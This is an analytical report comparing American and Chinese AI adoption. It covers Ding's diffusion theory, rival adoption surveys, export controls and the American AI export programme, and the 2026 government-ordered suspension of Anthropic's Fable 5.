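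The leader gains $20 million a year from 200 firms that each gain $100,000, while the follower gains $32 million from 400 firms that each gain $80,000. The leader gains less in total because its model is only a quarter more useful to each firm and half as many firms use it. To match the follower, the leader would have to get 120 more firms to use its model, or improve the model until it raised each firm's output by 16% ($160,000).

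Now suppose that only the leader's model can do the task. The leader still gains $20 million a year, but the follower gains nothing, however many firms use its model. This is true of the most serious browser attacks, which the best American models could carry out but Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not.

Even then, wide use matters once the follower catches up. If the follower gets an equally good model after seven months and 400 of its firms start using it immediately, it gains $40 million a year. Fourteen months after the leader started, the two countries will have gained the same total, and the follower's total will be larger from then on. The leader's advantage lasts only if it used the first seven months for something the follower can't undo, or if the follower's firms are slow to adopt the model.

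The example treats a model's quality and its number of users as separate, but a more reliable model may attract more users because its work takes less time to check. Ding accepts that invention and adoption are often connected, and that the country that pioneers a technology has a head start in adopting it. His argument matters most when a country is much better at inventing technologies than at adopting them, or the reverse.

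### How strong is the historical evidence?

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample. Ding also used statistics to test, across more countries, whether those with better software-engineering education computerized faster. That comparison strengthens the evidence for a link between skills and adoption, but it can't show that adoption decides which great power becomes the most powerful.

The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which kinds of education and training work, so that he isn't concluding that a country's institutions were good just because a technology spread there. Ding admits that he doesn't specify this. He says the form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but the purpose has always been to give more people the relevant engineering knowledge. That is reasonable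 as history, but without more detail it is hard to predict which country's training will suit AI.

Drezner raises a similar problem, that the theory is little use for planning if we can't identify a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy. Ding replies that researchers can measure early signs, such as how many fields build on a technology's patents. But one such study of patents from 2005 to 2010, which Ding cites in his 2022 paper, ranked television first and image analysis, a field closely tied to AI, sixth. These measures may help researchers rule out narrow technologies, but researchers can't use them to identify the next technology as important as electricity with much confidence.

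David Kang of the University of Southern California disputes the Japanese case. He argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was far smaller. He also blames Japan's slow growth since 1990 on complacency and a failure to reform the economy. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of its output per person.

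Ding answers that power depends on both economic size and efficiency. Japan's GDP per person reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, and its total GDP reached 71%, so he considers its challenge real. China's total GDP is now around 65% of America's, and it is much further behind in efficiency. But Ding's two figures for Japan can't use the same prices. He describes Japan as having half of America's population, so with 85% of America's GDP per person, its total GDP would be only about 43% of America's, not 71%.

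How a rival compares with America depends heavily on the measure. If we multiply total GDP by GDP per person, Japan at its peak scored 36% of the American level, even with the lower GDP figure, while China scores about 11% today. Adjusting for China's lower prices would raise its score. But few people would conclude that Japan in 1990 was a more serious military rival than China is now. The combined measure may be useful for judging economic leadership, but it leaves out much of what Washington worries about.

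Kang is right that population limited how large Japan's economy could become, but population can't explain why productivity stalled in some industries and not others. Ding's theory can explain that, but so could other causes, such as the slump after Japan's property and stock-market bubble burst around 1990, which probably hurt firms selling to Japanese households more than electronics exporters.

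Kang also cites one of Ding's own figures against him, that growth in total factor productivity accounted for 78% of China's economic growth between 1978 and 2007. China was clearly getting much more out of its workers and machines in that period. But Ding also reports that productivity growth slowed from 2.8% a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it, and he thinks China needs AI to spread widely to grow quickly again.

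### Will AI spread as slowly as electricity?

Factory owners had to buy equipment and rearrange their buildings before electricity paid off, but many firms can use AI on computers they already own, and the developer can improve the model without the customer doing anything. AI agents may also be able to write the software that connects a model to a company's records, which would reduce the work a firm has to do to adopt AI.

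The value of a lead depends on how long adoption takes. If AI takes 20 years to spread, a seven-month lead is 3% of that time, and differences in how well countries use AI could easily outweigh it. If it takes two years, the lead is 29% of that time.

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. This is a more serious problem for Ding than faster adoption, because his theory relies on a large supply of trained people. If AI could do engineers' work, a country short of engineers could run more copies of a model instead, and chips would become the main constraint. That would still favour the United States, but because of its compute rather than its universities.

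Ding gave his fullest answer to these points in the New Bazaar interview in December 2024. He called it reasonable to suggest that AI is different because it can help improve itself, but he expected commercial use to be messier, because people would still have to monitor AI systems, deploy them and reorganize work around them. He also allowed that the skills needed might change, and that using AI agents might come to depend more on good communication than on engineering.

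American national security experts had told Ding that AI might suddenly produce the equivalent of 100 million programmers and a decisive military advantage. He didn't claim to know that they were wrong, and compared everyone making such forecasts to monkeys throwing darts. He said they knew more about what was happening inside the leading laboratories, while he was looking at how similar technologies had spread in the past. He thought the debate needed both kinds of evidence.

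Ding's answer is most convincing for hospitals, banks and government agencies, where somebody has to take responsibility for mistakes. It is less convincing for software companies, which can often test an AI's work automatically and change their methods quickly. AI will probably spread faster than electricity, but at very different speeds in different industries.

### Does economic growth become power soon enough?

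Suppose wide use of AI makes one country's economy grow by 3% a year while its rival's grows by 2%. After 20 years the first economy will have gained about 22% on the second, which could pay for a much larger military, but after two years it will have gained only about 2%. Ding's theory is therefore a poor guide to a crisis over Taiwan in the next few years, where the weapons and cyber capabilities already in service would matter more.

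Ding told a congressional commission in 2023 that his argument had less bearing on military power, prestige and control of supply chains. But he added that armed forces also have a diffusion problem, since the first military to field an advanced system may be slow to get it to all its units.

Drezner also argues that few politicians have a reason to act in time if a shift in power begins decades before anyone can see it. Ding agrees that policies to spread technology are hard to sell, because their benefits are thinly spread and no powerful group lobbies for them. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included money for both semiconductor factories and scientific and technical training, but according to Ding, the factories got far more money and got it sooner.

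In his reply to the reviewers, published in October 2025, Ding wrote that the United States was "well positioned to win" the race to spread AI. He thought American policymakers were too concerned with stopping inventions from leaking to China. He argued that, at the very least, they should not harm their own country by turning away Chinese students who would add to its supply of AI engineers.

Ding has also argued that successful export controls could be dangerous. He fears that chip controls could make China a greater threat if they held back its whole economy, because it could become what the political scientist Michael Beckley calls a *peaking power*, a country whose long boom is ending and which may become more aggressive as a result.

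But his theory also gives Washington a reason to keep the controls. Ding describes them as an attempt to monopolize innovation, but they also slow the spread of AI through China's economy by limiting its supply of chips. If a country's long-run power depends on wide use, this may be the controls' most important effect. Whether it helps the United States depends on whether a poorer China would be less able to challenge the country or, as Ding fears, more willing to.

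## Who is putting AI to use in the economy

Most of Ding's evidence that technology spreads slowly in China predates ChatGPT, and many commentators now believe instead that America invents AI and China puts it to use. A commentary in Caixin Global (2025), a Chinese business publication, says Chinese firms quickly replicate and deploy each American breakthrough. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment, with AI in use in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

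Surveys of AI use put China ahead of the United States, level with it or far behind, depending on whom they cover and what they count as use, so they don't support the view that China is years ahead. China probably has at least twice as many AI users, and it has far more factory robots. American firms and hospitals seem to have better software for AI to connect to than Chinese ones do. None of the surveys measures whether AI has raised output more in China or in the United States.

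### The case for China

China has a national plan for spreading AI, and the United States has nothing as comprehensive. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI Plus plan in August 2025. It calls for the adoption of "intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by the end of the decade.

The AI Plus plan doesn't specify what its percentages are percentages of, so they don't necessarily mean that nearly every firm will use AI. Intelligent terminals include phones, computers, cars and household devices, so a family that buys a phone with a built-in AI assistant might count towards the target even if nobody uses the assistant. China could reach 70% without much change in how its factories or hospitals work. Qian complains that people who think China is winning often mistake ambitions for achievements, and AI Plus is easy to misread this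 way. The targets will still influence what officials and state companies buy, since they will want to show progress.

Robots are better evidence because they have been counted. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, China had just over 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, about five times as many as the United States, which had about 394,000. But China also has more than four times as many people of working age, so it has about 21 robots for every 10,000 of them, compared with 18 in the United States.

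Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so having many robots doesn't mean that a country's factories use much AI. But China's larger stock of robots does give it more places to install AI later, and for that the total matters more than the number per person. If better software let every robot do 5% more work, China would gain the equivalent of about 101,000 robots and the United States fewer than 20,000.

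Chinese people are also more optimistic about AI than Americans. Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency cites a Stanford HAI figure of 84%, more than double the American share. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece, quotes a Pew poll from March 2026 in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Workers who expect to benefit from a tool are more likely to try it. Local opposition can delay data centres, and in a Gallup poll in the spring, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. However, optimism doesn't show how much people use AI, and some Chinese respondents may be reluctant to criticize a technology that their government promotes heavily.

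Many reports also describe fast adoption. Gradient Flow's *The Real AI Race*, a blog post by a former chair of technology conferences in China, says that many Chinese hospitals started using DeepSeek's models within weeks of their release in January 2025. The hospitals used the models to sort pathology slides and write discharge summaries, while American hospitals would still have been testing such uses and reviewing them for privacy. The post also cites an IBM survey in which half of large Chinese companies were running AI in production, compared with about a third of large American ones.

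### The case for the United States

A November 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, argues that the United States leads in AI adoption and will keep its lead. It disputes a claim by Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and China specialist, that China is many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy.

The article's main argument is that a firm needs other digital tools before it can make good use of AI. American companies use cloud services more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software, such as programs that track customers, is about ten times as large. A company that already rents its accounting or sales software can often get AI features in the next update. A company that keeps its records on paper or in an old custom-built program has to organize its data and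 connect the AI on its own, which small firms rarely have the staff to do.

Both comparisons probably overstate the difference in how firms work today. The cloud figure resembles the one Ding gives for 2018, and the article supports it with a ranking from 2022, which placed the United States 17th of 76 countries and China in the bottom half. The size of the software market reflects prices as well as use. If an American firm pays $1,000 for a program and a Chinese firm gets a similar one free, the American firm adds $1,000 to its country's market and the Chinese firm adds nothing, although the two are equally well equipped. Relative to GDP, the tenfold difference falls to about 6.5-fold, because China's economy is around 65% as large.

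The article is more persuasive on hospitals. It examines the wave of DeepSeek installations that impressed foreign journalists in early 2025. Within months, analysts found that adoption was shallow, limited and slow. Hospitals mostly ran DeepSeek on stand-alone machines that weren't connected to their other software. Small hospitals often had no system for collecting the data the model needed. Many clinics, especially in the countryside, still keep patient records on paper, and electronic records are often incomplete or in incompatible formats. In the United States, 95% of doctors use electronic records.

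So Gradient Flow may be right that Chinese hospitals installed DeepSeek within weeks, and the *Foreign Affairs* article may also be right that many of them got little from it. Suppose AI can write a discharge summary that would take a doctor ten minutes. If the doctor spends six minutes typing the patient's details into a separate machine, the hospital saves four minutes per patient. If the model can read the records directly, the hospital saves all ten. One hospital with a connected system then saves as much time as two and a half similar hospitals with stand-alone machines, but a survey that counts the hospitals using AI would score the stand-alone group higher.

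OpenClaw, a free program for building personal AI assistants that can run commands, raises the same question about initial enthusiasm. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a mid-March 2026 count by the security company SecurityScorecard of 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States. The *Foreign Affairs* article says the excitement soon faded because the program had security flaws and didn't work well enough. Even at the program's peak, China had fewer than one copy for every 10,000 people of working age, and the United States had about two and a half times as many per person. The episode is weak evidence for either country. It did prompt Alibaba to release a more polished rival in May, which businesses may find easier to use.

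The article also repeats Ding's argument that universities and companies work together more closely in America than in China, and it updates one of his measures, the number of universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. Ding counted 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones for 2020 and 2021. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are 150 and 38, so the American advantage has shrunk from five and a half to one to nearly four to one. China also awarded about 50,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2022, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, but the article argues that Chinese courses often fail to teach what employers need.

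According to the article, AI Plus will probably do more harm than good. Local officials who follow the plan too literally might move money from health care, where AI has already proved useful, to "global cooperation", one of the plan's priorities. Beijing's preference for state companies and chosen champions could also keep poor products on the market when customers would otherwise have rejected them.

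These are real risks, but central direction could also help with some of the problems the article describes. If hospitals keep records in incompatible formats, the government could save each of them a lot of work by requiring a single format. Ding himself says that common standards help a general-purpose technology spread. AI Plus should therefore work better where everybody needs the same thing, such as a record format, than where each firm has to work out its own uses for AI.

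### Why the surveys disagree

IBM, the American software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft have published figures on AI adoption in the United States and China. CSIS compares three of these sources and concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in adoption.

| Survey | Date | Who it covers | What counts as use | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 2023 | Large companies | Running AI in production | About a third | Half |
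| SAS | July 2024 | Organizations | "Using GenAI" | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | People answering a business survey | Regular use at work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | Any use in the period | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft | Early 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | Any use in the period | 31.3% | 16.4% |

China leads in the older surveys of organizations, and the United States leads in the newer estimates for individuals. The surveys used different questions and covered different groups, which could explain the entire change in ranking, so the results don't establish that America has overtaken China since 2024.

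An organization can tell SAS it uses generative AI even if only one department has bought a chatbot. Far more Chinese organizations than American ones said they were using it, but slightly more American ones said they were "fully implementing" it. That fits the pattern in the hospitals, where many had the model but few had built it into their work.

CSIS at one point describes McKinsey's 56% and 57% as shares of organizations, but they are probably shares of people. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI only for work and 31% used it both for work and outside it, for a total of 56%. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%, for a total of 57%. On this reading, people in the two regions were about equally likely to use AI for work, but North Americans were more likely to use it outside work as well. McKinsey's regions are also wider than China and the United States, since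 North America includes Canada, for example.

The size of the firms surveyed matters just as much. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses of every size, most of which are small. In mid-2025, fewer than one in ten said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. So within about a year, American adoption was 65%, 57%, 26% or under 10%, depending on the survey. These differences are larger than any difference between the United States and China in the table.

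### Microsoft's figure for China is probably too low

McKinsey's surveys, as CSIS reports them, show AI use rising from 19% to 56% in Greater China and from 16% to 57% in North America. Microsoft publishes estimates several times a year, so its figures are more useful for following the recent trend. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that the share of working-age Americans using generative AI rose from 28.3% in the second half of 2025 to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which moved the United States from 24th to 21st in the world. It was still 21st in the second quarter, with 33.0%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Although American companies make the best models, the United States is far behind the United Arab Emirates (70.1%) and Singapore (64.3%) in using them.

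Microsoft put AI use in China at 15.4% in the first edition of its report and at 16.4% for early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*. If both countries' figures are right, the American lead grew from 11 percentage points to 15 in well under a year.

The Chinese figure is much less reliable than the American one. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that Microsoft starts with data from its own software, including over 1 billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other devices and for how many people are online. The Straits Times notes that Microsoft lacked consolidated data for China. The Polish business site Forsal.pl adds, in *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, that the measure covers visits to 19 AI tools and that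 official Chinese statistics put use much higher. In June 2025 the state-run China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI, more than a third of the population.

Microsoft's estimate seems too low when compared with the number of people using a single Chinese product. China has about 977 million people of working age, so Microsoft's 16.4% is about 160 million users. But 80,000 Hours says ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users, and LatePost's figure was 419 million. For Microsoft's estimate to be right, nearly three-fifths of the 380 million would have to be children, people over 64 or duplicate accounts, and no one of working age outside that user base could be using any AI product. Growth between early 2026 and the later count could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

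If all 380 million were separate people of working age, the Chinese share would be 39%, above Microsoft's latest figure for the United States. The true share is probably in between, because companies usually count monthly users by account or device. Neither side is neutral. ByteDance benefits from looking popular, Beijing has adoption targets to meet, and Microsoft sells AI products and sees much less of what Chinese people do on their phones. It is therefore unclear which country has the larger share of users.

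### The share of people or the number of people

Even if Microsoft is right that the share of working-age people who use AI is 1.7 times as high in the United States as in China, China has 2.6 times as many users. CSIS calculated that 26.3% of working-age Americans is 57.9 million people and 15.4% of working-age Chinese is 150.4 million.

| | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 15 to 64, first edition | 26.3% | 15.4% | United States |
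| Number of people, first edition | 57.9 million | 150.4 million | China |
| Share, early 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% | United States |
| Number of people, early 2026 | About 69 million | About 160 million | China |

The United States can't realistically have more AI users than China. With Chinese use at 16.4%, about 73% of working-age Americans would have to use AI to match China's number of users, a larger share than in the United Arab Emirates. By Microsoft's figures, however, the United States added about 11 million users between the two estimates and China about 10 million, though the United States has less than a quarter of China's population.

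The number of users matters most to AI companies, which can spread the cost of a new product over more customers and learn from how they use it. This gives China an advantage, although a smaller one when few users pay. The share of people who use AI matters more for productivity, because it shows how much of the economy AI could have changed. If AI makes every user 5% more productive, a country where 30% of workers use it becomes 1.5% more productive on average, regardless of the size of its workforce.

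A country's power depends on both the share of its people who use AI and the total number who do. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking by share, but few people would expect that to help it overtake the United States or China. A large country where only a small share of people use AI may still have enough users to staff its important industries and armed forces.

CSIS points out that American firms increasingly build services on Chinese open-weight models, so some of the use that counts as American adoption is also use of Chinese technology. The American firms benefit just as much, but this means a country can lead in AI use without its own companies supplying the models.

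### From trying AI to producing more

Microsoft counts someone who visits a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day. Suppose 30% of the people in one country ask a chatbot a single question each month, while 15% of the people in another use it on all 20 working days. The second country has half the share of users but ten times as many days of use per person. McKinsey's question about regular use avoids this problem, but regular use can still mean little more than tidying up emails.

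It is harder to find out whether AI has become part of how a firm works. Revenue is a rough indicator, because firms are unlikely to keep paying for a tool they have stopped using. OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as all Chinese models combined, which suggests that people use American models for more valuable work. But many of their customers live outside the United States, Chinese developers charge less, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines pays the developer nothing. Revenue is therefore evidence that America leads in use, but it does not show how large the lead is.

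Software developers leave better records than most workers, so we can see what AI has done to their activity. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing site GitHub and sells an AI coding assistant, reports that developers uploaded code changes 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. The number of new projects rose by 45%. Monthly contributions involving AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

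These figures show that developers use AI a great deal, but they don't measure how much more useful software there is. If an agent uploads ten small changes where a programmer would have uploaded one, the count rises tenfold without any more useful software being produced. Many of the new projects may be experiments that nobody ever runs. The increase is largest for contributions by agents, smaller for all code changes and smallest for new projects, so the increase in finished products is probably smaller still. The figures also cover the whole world, so they don't show whether American or Chinese developers have gained more.

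Employment figures are also hard to interpret. The number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, and in March 2026 it was about 4% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft thinks AI may have increased demand for software by making it cheaper to write, but says it is too early to know. Employment may also have risen because AI saved developers less work than the number of uploads suggests.

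Faster work at one stage may simply create a queue at the next. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found flaws in open-source software far faster than the maintainers could repair them. Productivity measured by flaws found would have risen hugely, but the software's users benefited only from the repairs. Likewise, a bank that uses AI to write loan reports twice as fast will lend no more if the same number of managers have to approve them.

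National statistics are even less useful for now. CSIS says that American GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, excluding information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes much of the spending on data centres. The calculation exaggerates how much the economy depended on data centres, because companies imported a lot of the equipment, and imports don't add to GDP. The growth that did come from building data centres isn't evidence that anyone is using AI to produce more, because it would have appeared even if the chips had then stood idle.

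CSIS describes a Chinese strategy of adapting AI to particular industries, based on the belief that this will bring benefits sooner than building better models. Neither CSIS nor the *Foreign Affairs* article measures whether this is happening. The article's evidence is about the conditions for using AI well.

Estimates of the number of Chinese AI users vary too widely to show whether the United States or China saves more working time with AI. Suppose AI saves every user 5% of their working time. With 33% of people using it, the United States would save about 1.7% of all its working time. China would save 0.8% if Microsoft's figure is right, but 1.9% if ByteDance's users are all separate people of working age. This calculation also leaves out any differences in how much time Chinese and American users save and what they do with it.

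Asking firms about their profits wouldn't settle the matter either. Competition in Chinese manufacturing is so fierce that total profits in the electric-car industry fell by a third between 2017 and 2024, according to CSIS, even as it became a powerful exporter. If AI makes Chinese manufacturers more efficient, they may have to pass most of the savings on to customers, many of them abroad. These firms could then report no gain from AI while taking business from foreign competitors.

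## The case that foreign markets are the prize

A Chinese manufacturer that uses AI to cut its prices may win foreign customers without earning more profit. On the market view, those customers are still valuable to China, because they come to depend on the manufacturer and the Chinese government can then threaten to cut off their supply.

Events in 2026 support this argument much better for chips than for models. In June the United States forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its best models. That showed the government's power over foreign users and gave them a reason to prepare for losing American AI.

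### How a customer becomes dependent

Suppose a group of hospitals pays $5 million a year for an American AI service. A rival offers an equally good one for $4 million, but switching would cost $3 million because the group would have to connect the new service to its records, retrain its staff and repeat the safety checks. Few hospitals would switch, since the savings would take three years to cover that cost and both services will be out of date by then.

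These costs also limit what a government can gain by threatening to cut the hospitals off. If it did, the hospitals would have to pay the $3 million at once and work without AI until the replacement was ready. If the interruption cost another $2 million, they would make concessions worth at most $5 million to avoid the cutoff, and somewhat less if we count what they would save on the cheaper service. With a backup system ready to run, they could ignore most of the threat, so the supplier would lose much of its leverage even if its sales stayed the same.

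Customers usually find it harder to switch chips than to switch models. Developers program Nvidia's chips with the company's own software, CUDA, and adapting their work to Huawei's chips takes time and skill. Many AI companies' models accept requests in similar formats, which often makes switching between them easier.

### Who makes the argument

David Sacks, who came to the White House from venture capital, said that America would be winning if 80% of the world used its technology. Nvidia uses the same argument to defend its foreign sales. The Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting exports, uses it too. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), the under secretary for trade says American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". The executive order behind the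 export programme also aims to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

Chinese officials give somewhat different reasons for spreading their technology. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found three recurring aims in Chinese policy documents on open AI: attracting developers and firms to a shared ecosystem, shaping technical standards, and relying less on foreign technology. The first two fit the view that foreign markets are the prize. The third is a defense against American leverage. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Xi Jinping called for "openness, cooperation and sharing". His government has an interest in presenting open models as generosity, but Chinese laboratories also release them because they lack the chips to serve every user themselves.

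People have used the market view to argue both for and against selling chips to China. Nvidia says the sales would bring in revenue and keep Chinese developers on CUDA. But Alibaba could use the same chips to offer better models and cloud services to the foreign customers that American companies want. The sales could also help Huawei abroad. Huawei has more orders at home than it can fill, so if Chinese buyers could get Nvidia chips instead, Huawei could export more of its own.

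Which argument is stronger depends on whether American companies could capture the Chinese market. Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips when Washington allowed the sales, so it seems unlikely to let Chinese developers depend on American chips for long. The market view is a better argument for selling to countries with no chip industry to protect than for selling to China.

### What happened with Huawei

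Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment by selling good products cheaply, often with the help of loans from Chinese state banks. It earned large revenues and helped write the 5G standards. There is no public case of Beijing using the equipment to shut down another country's network, but Huawei lost many of its customers in rich countries because of fears of shutdowns and spying.

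In July 2020 Britain told its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The government expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion, about £30 per person, and to delay 5G by two to three years. Britain depended on Huawei but could afford to stop, while many poorer countries kept their Huawei equipment.

The United States had more leverage over Huawei than Huawei's sales gave China over anyone else. Washington cut the company off from Google's apps in 2019 and from TSMC's advanced chips in 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by nearly 30% in 2021. Although Huawei had the largest share of its market, it depended on suppliers subject to American rules. But the restrictions also produced a competitor. Jin and colleagues describe how Huawei developed OpenHarmony, an open operating system that other companies can build on.

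The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this kind of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or stop others from using it (the *chokepoint effect*). A large market share gives a state these powers only if the hub is hard to avoid and the state can give orders to whoever runs it.

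American cloud services and closed models fit this description fairly well. A Chinese open-weight model running on a customer's own computers does not, because the customer's requests never reach China and the model keeps working without anyone's permission. But the chatbots and cloud services that Chinese companies run could give Beijing both kinds of power over their users.

### Who supplies whom

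OpenAI and Anthropic earn about ten times as much as all Chinese models combined, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. European firms depend heavily on foreign suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that non-EU suppliers provide over 80% of the bloc's key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, though that figure covers much more than AI.

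China does much better in free models. According to Jin and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models spread quickly among developers in China and the United States. Adoption grew about equally fast in the two countries at first but levelled off sooner among American developers. Researchers in the two countries refer to Chinese open models at similar rates, and company researchers in each country refer to both Chinese and American models.

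Outside developers also improve open models after release by fine-tuning them, or training them further for particular tasks. The study found that in every size class, the best fine-tuned versions matched or beat the official release on standard tests, with the biggest gains among small models. A laboratory that attracts many developers can therefore benefit from work it didn't pay for, although its competitors can use the same improvements.

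The study also examined whether American restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. It counted *forks*, the copies developers make of a software project to modify it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy events, projects associated with China gained an average of 0.143 extra forks per week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects, or about one every 83 weeks.

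The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips, which fits the idea that restrictions make open models more attractive. But other events may explain part of the difference. For example, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and DeepSeek's R1 model both came out in January 2025, and R1 would have attracted developers even without a new rule. The study describes its results as consistent with a policy effect, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

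American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but hardly mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models but avoid admitting it in legal documents. They may be right, but patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so most of those public by mid-2026 would date from before R1 made Chinese models famous. That makes them weak evidence of what American companies use now.

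Beijing also promotes Chinese AI through diplomacy. It opened a centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa) in 2024, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization a year later. In its 2025 plan for global AI governance, it promised shared resources and lower barriers for other countries. Free models are cheap for China to offer. China has much less to offer a country that wants a large data centre, because Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers.

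### The American export programme

The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program is the clearest attempt to put the market view into practice. It became the American SI Exports Program after the administration began calling AI "Super Intelligence". Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that each consortium had to name a target country or region and identify its foreign competitors there. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American.

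The programme received 78 applications by its June deadline. On 16 November the department named 33 consortia, which it will offer to foreign governments and companies. Stan (2026) calls the list a "menu" in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The consortia get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of their export licences and referrals for federal financing. From 30 November other groups could apply for support with a single deal, without having to supply every layer.

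This doesn't mean a foreign customer has bought anything. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection brings government support, not an export contract. It also counts only 19 companies leading the 33 consortia, because several lead more than one. Many of these companies are large and already sell abroad. Salesforce, for instance, says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries.

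In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the administration could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. They want it to use the programme as economic statecraft. Counting consortia can't show whether it is doing so. Better evidence would be a customer that was about to choose a Chinese supplier but changed its mind because of American help.

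The department is also making some sales harder. On the day it named the consortia, it issued the rule that tightened chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, with about 600 million people between them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule exempts chips for companies with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports them. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. That helps American companies win business there, but it makes the dependence very visible to their customers.

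### Switching off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone.

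The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. The company called the order a misunderstanding and, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic was defending its product, and the government hasn't published its evidence. The News International's *Fable 5 returns* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

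The episode showed that Washington can withdraw an American model worldwide within hours. It is weaker evidence that Washington can use this power to make other countries comply with its demands. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and still had Claude Opus 4.8, so few can have lost much. The government also made no demand that a foreign country could meet to regain access. American users lost access too, which would be a serious drawback if the aim were to put pressure on a country such as France.

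Next time, a company that checks its users' nationality may be able to block one country's citizens and keep serving everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for such checks.

European politicians and researchers took the shutdown as a warning. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reports that European leaders called for Europe to develop its own frontier models. By July, according to Frischholz's *Trumps Kill Switch*, the EU had a plan to reduce its dependence on large technology companies, partly through open-source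 software. In October, after the shutdown had ended, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the memory of it was strengthening Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

European companies have been slower to react. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Raconteur also cites cloud agreements that France's Thales and Spain's Telefónica signed with Google in May. Those agreements came before the shutdown, so they can't show how companies responded to it.

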